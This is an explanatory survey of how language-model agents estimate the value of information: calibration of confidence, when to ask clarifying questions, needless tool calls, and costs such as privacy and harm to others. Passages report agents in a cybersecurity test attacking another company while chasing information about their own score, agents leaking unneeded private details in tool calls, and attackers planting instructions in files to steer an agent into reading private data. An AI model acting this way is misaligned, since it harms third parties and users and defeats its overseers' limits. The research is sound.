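An agent that calculates the value of information has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, since a perfect answer about the ticket is worth 10 points times the probability that its present choice is wrong. This estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the bookings the assistant is 70% sure about should turn out right. An assistant can rank cases correctly by confidence and still misjudge when to ask. Suppose it reports 0.99 when its true chance of being right is 0.8, and 0.95 when it is 0.6. The ranking is correct, but the assistant values a perfect answer at 0.1 and 0.5 points instead of 2 and 4. If asking loses it 1 point, it asks in neither case when it should ask in both.

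### Getting a probability out of a language model

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the stated probabilities tend to be too high. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of about this size report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

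Larger models are also overconfident when they work as agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered their estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about the same for correct and incorrect solutions, and the calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.01 from rescaling the original estimates.

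Rescaling can't make the estimates more informative, though. A correct solution received a higher estimate than a faulty one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rescaled estimates must therefore stay close to 35% for nearly every task, so an agent using them would check almost everything or almost nothing.

A developer with access to the model's internals can use token probabilities instead. A language model writes in short pieces of text, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each one, so the developer can calculate the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The result depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only the prompt. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The first score was usually too low, and the second was always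 too high. In 8 of 20 settings, changing the prompt reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model's answer probabilities misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) suggests this may be because the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to write. By the time the model reaches the answer, the probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

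Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If seven samples out of ten say "flexible", the agent gives that answer a probability of 0.7. This produces a probability for every answer, which the formulas need, but it takes extra computation and fails when the model repeats the same mistake. An agent that treats unanimous samples as certain will calculate that asking anyone has no value, even when the samples are wrong. Kaihua Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi found that reasoning makes this worse. In all ten comparisons, it raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match.

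The remaining method is to train a separate predictor on cases where the outcome is known, often a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. The probes predicted this better than the model's stated confidence did, including on other sets of factual questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe ranked a solvable programming task above an unsolvable one 88% of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone was right 66% of the time, so a probe can do fairly well using a superficial cue that may not hold elsewhere. Probes also need labelled examples and access to activations, which commercial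 providers rarely give.

None of the four is reliably calibrated without correction. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and a model's rating of its own answer on 50 science questions, and the differences were within the margin of error. Even after correction, the estimates are less accurate on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates a method that combines agreement with stated confidence. Calibration training cut the method's error from 18% to 10% on the kind of questions used in training, and from 31% to 18% on other kinds. A designer therefore needs a record of outcomes from the agent's own job.

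### What overconfidence costs, and why it persists

Suppose that 70% of travellers with a certain profile need the flexible ticket, but the assistant puts the probability at 95%. It calculates that a perfect answer is worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points. If asking carries a 1-point deduction, the assistant books without asking and scores 7 on average, when asking would have scored 9 after the deduction. An assistant that puts the probability at 50% overestimates the value of an answer, so it asks when it should not if the deduction is between 3 and 5 points.

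| Belief in flexible (truth: 0.7) | Calculated value of a perfect answer | Asking costs 1: choice and real net score | Asking costs 4: choice and real net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | asks, 9 | asks, 6 |
| 0.70 | 3 | asks, 9 | books, 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | books, 7 | books, 7 |

A wrong belief matters only if the penalty for asking falls between the calculated value of asking and its real value. The overconfident assistant loses up to 2.5 points per booking by not asking when the penalty is between 0.5 and 3, and the underconfident one loses up to 2 by asking when it is between 3 and 5.

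Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same pattern in a test with money at stake. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined.

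Overconfidence that stops an agent from asking is hard to correct because the agent never sees the answers that would show it was wrong. The assistant whose belief is 0.95 books flexible tickets for everyone, and it has no evidence against that belief unless travellers complain. If it asked ten travellers, about three would probably say "cheap", and three or more such replies would have a probability of only about 1% if its belief were right. Asking would also improve the ten bookings by 2 points each, after deducting the penalty for asking. The assistant's one-step estimate counts each question as a loss of 0.5 points because it leaves out what the assistant would learn about later travellers.

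An underconfident agent keeps asking questions, so it collects the evidence that would correct it. If an agent learns only from the replies it gets, its lasting errors will therefore tend to be overconfident ones, because they stop it from asking. A designer can counter this by having the agent ask in a small random share of cases regardless of its estimate, or by using people's judgements of its questions to correct the estimate.

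However, evidence helps an agent only if the agent uses it. Barkan and colleagues told each model the result of every contract it accepted. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, though it became no better at telling which ones it could complete. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

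Agents can also underestimate their chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the programming tasks. With three quarters of the work done, Claude Opus 4.5's estimate had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. Its confidence dropped somewhat more on tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed. An agent that asked for help because of such doubts would interrupt people at least as often on tasks it was going to solve as on tasks it was going to fail.

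### Possibilities missing from the list

So far the assistant has misjudged how likely each ticket is to be the right one, but the right one has always been on its list. Suppose the traveller has cancelled the trip. If the assistant considers only "needs flexible" and "needs cheap", it gives cancellation a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. The assistant is certain that the traveller would answer yes to "are you still going?", so it calculates that asking has no value. The formula omits the value of discovering possibilities the agent has not considered.

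One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a probability of 0.1, that leaves 0.63 for flexible and 0.27 for cheap. If the assistant would also score 10 in this case when it knew what the traveller wanted, booking flexible without asking has an expected score of 6.3. The closed question "flexible or cheap?" raises that only to 9, because it can't reveal that the traveller wants neither. The open question "what do you need?" raises it to 10. The open question is worth 3.7 and the closed one 2.7, so the open one is better unless it takes over 1 point more of the traveller's effort. Without "something else" on the list, the assistant would value both at 3 and choose whichever took less of the traveller's effort.

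The difference in value between the two questions is always 10 times the probability of "something else", and the designer has little basis for choosing that probability. At 0.01, the open question is worth only 0.1 more. It is also unclear how the agent should update that probability after a reply, because it would need to know how likely the reply would be if the unspecified possibility were true, and "something else" doesn't predict any particular reply.

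Every question in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment included the option "not enough information to answer". Without a search tool, the five models picked it for 43% to 77% of the news questions and almost never for the general ones, so they could often identify questions they lacked the information to answer. With a search tool, Mistral Small did not search on 152 of 191 news questions, and it answered "not enough information" on 90 of those 152. It was right on 38 of the 39 it did search. The model seems to have detected that it lacked information without searching for it, although each question was run only once.

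An agent has to estimate the value of an open question before asking it. It does this by imagining replies, usually with the same language model that left the possibility out, so the replies may leave it out too. Sampling more replies helps less if they are all alike. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi's smaller model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off, partly because it made fewer mistakes with reasoning. REVOIR, an assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, represents its belief as a weighted set of guessed intents, so it can also leave out an intent.

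A reply that was improbable under every possibility the agent listed suggests that the list may be missing the right one. If the traveller answers "what trip?", the assistant should rebuild its list instead of picking the ticket that fits the reply least badly. But the agent can only get this warning after it has asked a question, and only if it lets the person answer outside the options.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

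In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (February 2026), Wenxuan Ding, Tomlin and Durrett tested whether a language model makes better choices about information when it receives explicit probabilities. Their method estimates the probabilities separately, writes them into the prompt and lets the model decide what to do. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason before answering, on three tasks. In each task, gathering more information multiplies the final reward by a discount factor below 1 instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

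The simplest task has three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The model can commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount γ. If the probabilities are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and γ is 0.2, committing to the likeliest box yields 0.68 on average, while checking it first yields 0.19. Over 100 such games, the model followed the optimal strategy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason, 23% when it lacked the probabilities, and 20% when it had them but couldn't reason. The first comparison is uneven because the model had no other way to learn the probabilities, but the second shows that it needs to reason to use them. The paper's short rule, to check whenever no box's probability exceeds γ, isn't quite right, because committing is better with three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4. The researchers scored the games with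 a correct calculation from their appendix instead.

In the second task, the model answers 1,000 questions about obscure facts and may search once before each answer. Searching is worthwhile if

γ · p_ret ≥ p_da

where p_da is the probability of answering correctly from memory and p_ret the probability after a search. Put in terms of net value, the value of information is p_ret − p_da and the acquisition cost is (1 − γ) · p_ret. Both the baseline and the new method received γ and an average figure for p_ret. Only the new method received an estimate of p_da for each question.

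The researchers got that estimate by asking the model for its confidence and correcting that figure with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on questions with known answers. The calibration error fell from 0.618 to 0.029.

| Strategy | Searches | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
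| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Reasoning and estimated probabilities | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The correction was essential because an agent that put its raw confidence into the formula would almost never have searched. An error of 0.618 with an accuracy near 0.23 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 0.84, but γ never exceeded 0.65, so searching could be worthwhile only when p_da was below about 0.38. The model without estimates avoided this problem because it rarely turned its confidence into a number. It tended to answer if it had a plausible candidate and to search otherwise. That heuristic worked fairly well, and explicit probabilities improved the reward by only 0.010. The paper gives no significance test for this difference.

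The third task is to read a data file in an unknown format. The model has to work out which character separates the columns (comma, semicolon or tab), which quotation mark the file uses, and whether to skip a header row. Testing any of these discounts the model's reward slightly. Running code on a guess also discounts it, usually by a different amount. File names contain hints. For example, "_eu" makes a semicolon more likely. A small predictor with 4.4 million parameters, trained on 1,400 examples, uses the name to estimate the probability of each option. It picks the right option 67% of the time, which is about as well as possible because the researchers drew the formats at random from distributions with that much uncertainty.

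The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, with and without these probabilities in the prompt. They tested it on 300 new tasks with four penalties for running code.

| Model | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no probabilities | 2.67 | 1.42 | 0.958 | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 0.945 | 0.240 |
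| Trained, no probabilities | 2.13 | 1.39 | 0.997 | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 0.991 | 0.268 |

Training alone raised the reward more than the probabilities did, but the resulting model always ran a test before any code, even when the cost of running code was low. Its training examples had contained the same link between names and formats. The model trained with probabilities sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as the cost of code rose. Its advantage over ordinary training was significant when a code run cost half as much as a test or the same amount (0.022 and 0.012 points), but not when it cost two or four times as much. A fixed rule of running code first, assuming the most likely format, did about as well at the three lower costs, so the method's main benefit was that nobody had to choose the right rule for each cost in advance.

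Explicit probabilities don't guarantee a good choice. In an example meant to illustrate cost-aware reasoning, the trained model had a probability of 0.85 for the semicolon separator, 0.59 for the quotation mark and 0.61 for not skipping a row. It tested the separator, which it was most sure of, and the quotation mark. If each code run tries one format, its expected reward was then at most about 0.16. Testing the quotation mark and row skipping while assuming the semicolon would have given about 0.19.

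Ding and colleagues also degraded the probabilities to see how much their quality matters. The average reward was 0.269 with accurate probabilities. It fell to 0.251 when they corrupted 40% of the predictions or gave every option equal probability, and to 0.203 when they put 95% of the probability on wrong options. As in the ticket example, confidently wrong probabilities were much more harmful than uninformative ones. The noisy predictions did not help on average, since the model achieved 0.259 after training without any probabilities. Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method tolerates errors well and that noisy predictions still help.

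All three tasks also give the model a complete list of possibilities. The true format is always one of twelve combinations, and each test reports the correct option without error. The experiments don't test whether the model can recover when its prompt gives probabilities only for incorrect formats, as would happen if a file used vertical bars between its columns.

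## Acquisition cost, and the costs an agent leaves out

In the ticket example, a single number stood for everything the assistant gives up by asking. In practice, that number has to cover the money and computing time spent looking up fares. It also has to cover the interruption when the assistant writes to the traveller, and the chance that the fare may rise before they reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) names three costs of asking a person during a long task: interruption, delay and lost trust. An agent's queries can have other costs, some of which fall on people who have nothing to do with the task.

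| Cost | Usual unit | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Currency | A fee for each search of a fares database | User or developer |
| Computation | Tokens or processor time | Reading ten pages of search results | Developer |
| Delay | Minutes or hours | The flight fills up while the assistant waits | User |
| Effort and interruption | Minutes of attention | The traveller leaves a meeting to reply | User |
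| Privacy | None | The assistant reads old emails to guess a budget | Whoever the emails are about |
| Trust | None | The traveller stops using the assistant | User and developer |
| Harm to third parties | Depends on the harm | A hotel clerk answers the same question from a hundred assistants | People outside the task |

### Putting the costs on one scale

The agent can subtract a cost only if it is in the same units as the outcome. For costs that fall on the user, a designer can make the conversion by asking what risk of a mistake the user would accept to avoid the query. Suppose a wrong ticket loses 10 points, and the traveller wants the assistant to ask whenever the chance of a wrong ticket is above 5%. A question then costs 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points. If the traveller would pay £100 to avoid the wrong ticket, each point is worth £10, so a search that costs 5p takes off 0.005 points.

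A wrong exchange rate makes an agent ask too often or too rarely. A perfect answer is worth 10 points times the chance of a mistake, so the assistant asks when that chance is more than a tenth of the question's cost in points. If the designer sets the cost at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the assistant asks whenever it is less than 99.5% sure. On a booking with a 1% chance of a mistake, it then gains an expected 0.1 points but uses 0.5 points of the traveller's patience. If the designer sets the cost at 5, the assistant never asks, because with two tickets its chance of a mistake is at most one half. Guessing instead of asking can lose up to 4.5 expected points on one booking. A needless question loses at most 0.5, but an assistant that sets the cost too low may ask many of them.

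No single rate suits everyone. Zhang and Choi point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that the right time to ask depends on how much a user values speed and convenience over care. An agent may therefore have to learn the rate from each user's reactions.

The discount factor that Ding and colleagues used increases the cost of a query when more is at stake. A factor of 0.95 takes 0.5 points off a booking worth 10 and 50 points off a contract worth 1,000. This is appropriate when a query delays the whole benefit, but not when it incurs a flat search fee.

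For machine costs, market prices supply a rate. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, convert everything into tokens:

Cost = generated tokens + 0.25 · input tokens + 500 · searches

They divide the total by the number of correct responses, counting it as correct when a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a correct response took an average of about 720 tokens without search and 1,020 with it. These averages understate how many tokens it takes to gain a correct response by searching. Search raised the share of correct responses by only three or four percentage points, so each additional correct response took roughly 6,000 tokens. That figure should be compared with the value of a correct response, which the measure does not specify.

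### How people weigh questions against mistakes

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make this trade-off as the theory suggests. They predicted that uncertainty would prompt more clarifying questions when acting wrongly had worse consequences. Their measure, expected regret, is how much worse the best action now is, on average, than acting with full information. It equals the value of a perfect answer, which is 3 points for the booking assistant.

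In the first experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The customer either almost certainly wants one kind of drink or is equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks. The bar has either two or four drinks of each kind. Participants chose whether to list one kind, list the other, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted.

Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind, and δ the effort of listing everything. Listing the likelier kind scores 1 − ε on average, listing everything scores 1 − δ, and a bartender who knew what the customer wanted could score 1. The expected regret is therefore the smaller of the two shortfalls:

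Expected regret = min(ε, δ)

When the list is short, uncertainty hardly matters because the bartender can recite the whole list. Consistent with this, the odds of asking with eight drinks were about five times as high under high uncertainty as under low uncertainty. With four drinks, there was no credible difference in asking, and uncertain participants more often listed every drink instead.

The model turns regret into a probability of asking with an S-shaped curve. With the average fitted values, this is

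P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 · (regret − 0.18)))

The fitted regret for eight drinks is 0.32 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty, which gives probabilities of about 62% and 49%. For four drinks, the regret is 0.11 in both cases, which gives about 44%. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the 0.18 could represent the cost of asking, though they did not vary that cost. The model predicted responses better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the effort of a full answer.

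The first experiment varied the effort of a safe answer, and the second varied the damage from a mistake. In the second, about 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act on a possibly ambiguous instruction or to ask about it. The mistakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by 4.5 points. Adding a second possible action raised it by 21.2 points when stakes were high (95% interval 15.7 to 26.6) and by 18.6 points when they were low (13.3 to 24.0). These intervals overlap heavily, and the paper reports no test of the difference. So uncertainty and higher stakes each prompted questions, but this experiment gives little evidence that uncertainty matters more when stakes are high. The first experiment better supports the predicted interaction, though for a different kind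 of cost from the cost of mistakes.

A third possible action raised the rating for asking by only 0.03 points. If the actions are equally likely to be right, the chance of a wrong guess is zero with one action, one half with two and two thirds with three, so expected regret predicts a smaller but not negligible second increase. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare actions. They have not yet fitted the model to the second experiment because they see "no obvious common currency" for wasted time and irreversible damage.

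### Needless searches and tool calls

Language-model agents often make queries that add too little to be worth making. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models school-level arithmetic problems, first without tools and then with the option of using them. On problems that a model could solve without tools at least half the time, it made 0.93 tool calls on average. The six frontier models' use of tools depended little on need. They averaged 0.53 calls on these easy problems and 0.58 on the hard ones, although tools raised their accuracy on the hard ones from 16% to 46%.

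The frontier models' accuracy on easy problems fell from 93% to 86% when they had tools. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the clutter that tool calls add to the model's context. But they picked the easy problems using the same tool-free runs that served as the baseline, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-5.2 also lost 4.3 percentage points while making one call per ten problems. For the calls alone to explain this loss, over 40% of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

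Searching can also do harm. Xie and colleagues found that, across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 56% to 69% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 55% to 48%. When o4-mini could search more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches while its costs kept rising. Search can hurt these models because they don't update correctly on misleading results, and free information is only guaranteed to have non-negative expected value for an agent that updates correctly.

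One cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer and so does not penalize unnecessary calls. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use rose by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. A fixed penalty per search is simpler, but *SAAS* (2026) reports that it does not reliably separate useful searches from needless ones while the model is still changing.

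Telling a model that tools are expensive is an even cruder approach. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, added the instruction "expensive, use sparingly" to the prompt. For each call per task that this eliminated, a small Qwen3 model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, where it needed the tools. In the same paper's figures, Llama-3.3-70B lost only half a point per eliminated call on hard tasks and improved on the others, although Sun and colleagues say the pattern holds across model sizes.

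A probe on the model's internal activations worked better, ranking a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time. Using the probe's prediction to write the opening words of the model's response reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

Some of the highest estimates of waste depend on hindsight, and a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model judged that a 9-billion-parameter agent could have dropped or merged 61% of its calls on GAIA, a set of research tasks. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) measures the "wasted tail", the searching an agent does after it stops finding useful evidence. The median was 1 round for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b. The paper interprets the long tails as rational persistence by agents that still lack the answer, though their searches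 could not have found it.

A fairer test uses only what the agent knew at the time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies agents choosing suppliers, scores each decision by how much it raises the expected total cost over that of the best available decision. An unlucky search then counts as waste only if another decision had a lower expected cost at the time. The calculation requires an exact model of the task, which the researchers had because they built it.

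### Asking for clarification in long tasks

Pu and colleagues created 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from well-specified tasks in office work, software repair and the use of online tools. Agents could ask a language model playing the user for the missing information. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, and the gains are in percentage points.

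| Model | Online tools: attempts with a question | Gain from asking | Software repair: attempts with a question | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 12% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0% | −1 |

On the tasks with online tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved as much as GPT-5.2 while asking far fewer questions. In software repair, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask questions helped, and it succeeded on 91% of tasks, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

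Pu and colleagues compare models by gain per question, which favours agents that ask rarely. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question, but GPT-5.2 gained more in total (6.5 points against 4.8). An agent should keep asking as long as the next question is worth the user's time, even if this lowers its average gain per question. Deciding when to stop therefore requires putting a value on the user's time, which Pu and colleagues leave to future work.

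They did vary the apparent cost of asking. In 300 attempts at the online-tool tasks, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. It asked 124 questions for the executive and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. With the original prompt it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and for the waiting user it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions came with 6.6 more points, and the next 80 with only 2.3. If each question has an acquisition cost of 0.05 points on this measure, the original prompt is the best of the three. The prompts also told the model when to interrupt and when not to guess, so the experiment doesn't show that it can weigh a cost for itself.

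Newer models still ask too little in some settings, and often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases with an unstated requirement. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% about something the user had already said, and the rest about no requirement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, the best agent obtained 44% of the information that it could get only by asking.

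An agent can also ask many questions and still miss the ones it needs to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), GPT 5.3 Codex asked between 1 and 1.5 questions per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four. Only 40% of Claude's questions were on target (precision), and they covered 49% of what it needed to ask about (recall). Raising the cost of a question would cut some of the useless questions, but it wouldn't make the agent ask the ones it missed.

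### Costs missing from the formula

If the designer leaves out a cost, the agent treats it as zero. Loss of privacy is easy to leave out because a query can disclose information as well as collect it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examined the tool calls of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Llama model on 20 everyday tasks. Between 81% and 87.5% of the calls contained private details that the tool didn't need. To check the weather for a medical appointment, an agent sent the clinic's street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the city would have been enough. A prompt about privacy helped, but in the best case more than a third of calls still contained unneeded private details.

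A test that looks only for leaks misses an agent that reads a private record it doesn't need but never repeats what it read. *PrivacySkills* (2026) therefore evaluates whether agents avoid unnecessary access.

The cost an agent assigns to a question has to depend on how many it has already asked, because the effect on trust is not the same for each question. The traveller may not mind three questions but give up on the assistant at the tenth. An agent that subtracts a fixed 0.5 points for each question will ask the tenth if the answer is worth 1 point, even though it would lose the benefit of every later booking if the traveller gave up.

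Harm to third parties is the easiest cost to overlook, since the people affected usually have no way to give the agent feedback. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test was scored. There is no evidence that they computed a value of information, but their pursuit of information about their own score harmed another company.

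### Prices or fixed limits

Adding the missing cost to the formula doesn't always keep an agent from doing harm. Suppose reading a private file has a cost of 20 points and the information in it is worth 100. The net value is 80, so the agent reads the file. If a rule forbids reading it, the agent rules out that query before calculating anything, however much the information is worth. Raising the cost to 101 would also keep the agent from reading the file in this case, but it would read the file if another task made the information worth 102.

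Prices let the decision depend on the stakes. The file might be a medical record that shows whether a patient is allergic to a drug. A flat prohibition on reading it would prevent snooping but also give up the 80 points. Quotas also ignore the stakes. With a limit of five questions, the agent has no reason to hold back on the first five and can't ask a sixth, however valuable it is.

But a 20-point penalty for reading the file protects it only if the agent's estimates are right. If the information is worth 10 points and the agent values it at 100, it reads the file and loses a net 10 points. This error is more likely when the agent compares many queries and picks the one with the highest estimate, because that estimate is often too high. The penalty also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. If the file belongs to the traveller's colleague, the traveller gets the 100 points while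 the colleague loses 20.

Fixed limits are attractive for security because they don't depend on the agent's estimates. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers often give agents access to far more than a request needs. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. It also creates a vulnerability that anyone who can plant instructions in a file or tool the agent reads could exploit. An attacker who can inflate the agent's estimate of a file's value can get the agent to read it however high the acquisition cost is set, but can't get the agent past a block that other software enforces. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such design, AirGapAgent, which gives the agent only the user data that the task requires.

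The same paper lists as an unsolved problem how to grant an agent minimal access, without burdening the user, when nobody knows at the start what data the task will require. If the agent requests permission for every file, it protects privacy but constantly interrupts the user. A limit on access also covers only the routes its designer thought of, so an agent that is not allowed to open a file might ask someone else what it contains.

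A designer can use limits to rule out some queries and prices to rank the rest. Prices suit fees, delays and interruptions, where the user who bears them also benefits. Limits are safer where the harm is irreversible or falls on someone who gets nothing in return. The agent can still ask the file's owner for an exception. If asking uses up 1 point and the owner agrees, the agent keeps 79 of the 80 points. If the owner refuses, the file stays closed.

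## Computing the estimate with a language model

In the ticket examples, the probabilities and scores were given, but an agent built on a language model has to produce them itself. It has to list the possibilities and some candidate questions, predict the likely replies, and estimate how each reply would change its beliefs. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to estimate, for a post that left something out, how likely each answer to a question was and how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. Newer systems get such estimates by prompting a general-purpose model, so developers don't have to train a predictor for each task.

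### The algorithm of Dong and colleagues

The agent that Dong and colleagues built goes through five steps at every turn:

1. It prompts the model for a few candidate questions (five in the guessing games), each with a closed set of replies.
2. It has the model assign a probability to every possibility on a list, such as 15 diseases. This is the belief, and the best action under it gives V(b), the value of acting now.
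3. For each question, it has the model predict the user's reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each reply.
4. It adds each imagined question and reply to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again. Averaging the value of the best action over the replies gives V_post.
5. It subtracts V(b) and the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

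If the agent considers five questions with two possible replies each, it has to make ten new estimates of the belief before every decision. Long lists of possibilities are also a problem, so for flights the agent estimates the user's preferences one feature at a time, for example whether the user wants a lower fare, wants a higher fare or doesn't mind. Eight features with three states each have 6,561 combinations but need only 24 separate probabilities. However, the belief then can't represent links between features, such as that people who pay more for speed usually also dislike layovers.

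Step 4 departs from the theory. Under Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each reply, average to the prior, but a language model that estimates each belief separately may not satisfy this rule. Suppose the assistant considers asking the colleague who is right 70% of the time, and the model shifts its estimates too far in response to the imagined replies. It puts the probability of "flexible" at 0.90 after one reply and 0.30 after the other, instead of the correct 0.84 and 0.50. The assistant then calculates an expected score of 0.58 × 9 + 0.42 × 7 = 8.16, and so values a worthless opinion at 1.16 points. A designer could catch this error because the weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.65 instead of 0.70. But estimates of 0.92 and 0.40 would pass the check and still overvalue the opinion by about 0.9 points.

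### Results on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the agent on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two are guessing games, in which the agent earns 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100 or 10 points for identifying the right disease out of 15. In the third task, the agent sees five of a user's earlier flight choices and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer. In the fourth, the researchers remove details from a user's request, the agent shops on a simulated website, and GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

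They compared it with four simpler strategies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several question counts and thresholds. The table gives the best baseline's score in each case, after deducting 0.01 or 0.05 points per question. The score for the guessing games works out as the sum of ten animal games and one diagnosis, so its maximum is 20.

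| Task | Model | Cost 0.01: VoI agent | Cost 0.01: best baseline | Cost 0.05: VoI agent | Cost 0.05: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Guessing games | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights | GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Flights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping | GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
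| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

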